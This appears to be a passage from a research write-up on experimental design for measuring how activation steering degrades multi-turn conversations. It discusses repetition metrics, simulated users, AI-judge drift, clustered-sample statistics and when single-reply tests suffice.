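The split might differ if the unsteered text were processed under steering instead, because altered states could do less harm when the text is normal. Running both versions would show whether the effects of the two paths simply add up or reinforce each other. Recomputing a cache can also change its rounding slightly, so the experimenter should recompute the cache of the unsteered conversation as well. Decoding rules don't need this extra condition because they have no cache path.

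The basic test uses fixed user messages, so it leaves out the user's reactions. A second version could let a simulated user respond freely for the first 19 turns, then send all the copies the same last message. A larger history effect in this version would suggest that the user's reactions amplify the damage.

In the closest published experiment, Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with neutral text. Their results also show why each condition needs several runs. They picked 60 replacements with large effects and ran each one twice more at a temperature of zero. Only 43 of the 60 gave the same result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

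### Where the measurements go wrong

A longer conversation can raise a repetition score considerably even if the model's writing doesn't change. Suppose each earlier reply contains 1% of the four-word sequences in a new reply, independently of the others. The share of sequences that have appeared before is then 1% at turn 2, 8.6% at turn 10 and 17.4% at turn 20. Comparing conversations at the same turn solves most of this problem, but a very repetitive history contains fewer different sequences to match, so the score could still understate the damage.

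Separate averages for concept expression and fluency can also mislead. In the last three turns of the 20-turn test, 59% of the replies steered with Linear-AcT expressed the concept and 76% were fluent, but only 37% met both criteria, just above the lowest possible overlap of 35%. Nearly all of the replies that weren't fluent expressed the concept, so the method tended to produce either the concept or readable text. Researchers should therefore score both qualities in the same reply before averaging.

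Simulated users can distort test results. A copy of the tested model, as in the conversations by Herbster and colleagues, may share the model's favourite phrases or pick up its habits, and both would add repetition that a person might not write. The simulated user can also account for much of the variation in results. When Laban and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of zero, the gap between its best and worst runs was 51.0 points with the user's temperature at 1 and 30.5 points with the user's temperature at zero. Lowering the model's own temperature while the user's stayed at 1 made no real difference. Repeating a test with a different model as the user would be a useful check.

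An AI judge may not stay the same either. Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran switched their benchmark of multi-turn conversations to a new judge, revised about 54 tasks and ranked the models again (*MultiChallenge Update*). They did this to make the scores more reliable, but as a result the old and new scores are not directly comparable. In a crossed test, the same version of the judge should score replies from all conditions together, in random order and without condition labels. Including a few old replies in every batch also helps, since a change in their scores would reveal a change in the judge.

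### Counting conversations instead of replies

Replies in one conversation resemble each other, especially if the model gets stuck in a loop. Treating them as independent makes a result look far more certain than it is. If there are N conversations of m replies each, and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same conversation, the data are worth about

N·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent replies. Thirty conversations of 20 turns contain 600 replies, but with ρ at 0.5 they are worth only about 57. For a success rate of 80%, the standard error is then 5.3 percentage points instead of 1.6.

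Li and colleagues handled this by resampling whole conversations when they calculated the uncertainty of their single-reply replacements. Sometimes even a conversation is too small a unit to resample. *Found in Conversation* ran roughly 100 instructions ten times each, for about 1,000 conversations per model and condition, and lists the small number of instructions as a limitation. More runs would improve the estimates for those instructions but wouldn't show how the model handles others.

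In a crossed test, the experimenter can calculate each effect within each scenario and then average across scenarios, which removes differences in difficulty between them. If scores in each condition vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting the 16-point history effect with 80% probability would take about ten scenarios, while detecting the 6-point interaction would take almost 90. The history effect is enough to establish compounding.

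### When one reply is enough

Single-reply tests are still the sensible place to start. Each scenario needs only two replies, one with the intervention and one without, while a crossed test at four points in a 20-turn conversation, including the recomputed cache, needs 56 replies. Herbster and colleagues compared many combinations of layer and strength, which would be impractical with full conversations. Short texts are also more practical for people to rate. For example, Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 single replies to check their AI judge.

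Single replies are easier to reproduce, too. With the temperature at zero, the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst runs was 2.8 points when it was given the whole task at once, but 29.7 points when it was given the task in pieces, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. A one-word difference early on can make two conversations diverge, and each then builds on its own text.

Huang and colleagues found that many messages make sense on their own, and for these a single reply is also a fairly realistic test. Laban and colleagues saw no loss in performance on a translation task in which each turn added two sentences, probably because the model could translate them without relying much on its earlier work. In such cases, a test of single replies may predict performance well, unless the intervention leaves something in the history that later replies copy.

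A single-reply test can also rule out settings that produce poor text or no effect from the start. The few that pass can then go through a crossed test, which may need fewer replies in total if it uses long conversations instead of short ones. With a fresh loss of 4 points and a carry-over of 0.8, the history effect is only 3.2 points at turn 2, and detecting it would take about 150 scenarios, or 900 replies. At turn 20, ten scenarios and about 420 replies would be enough, unless the scores vary much more by then.
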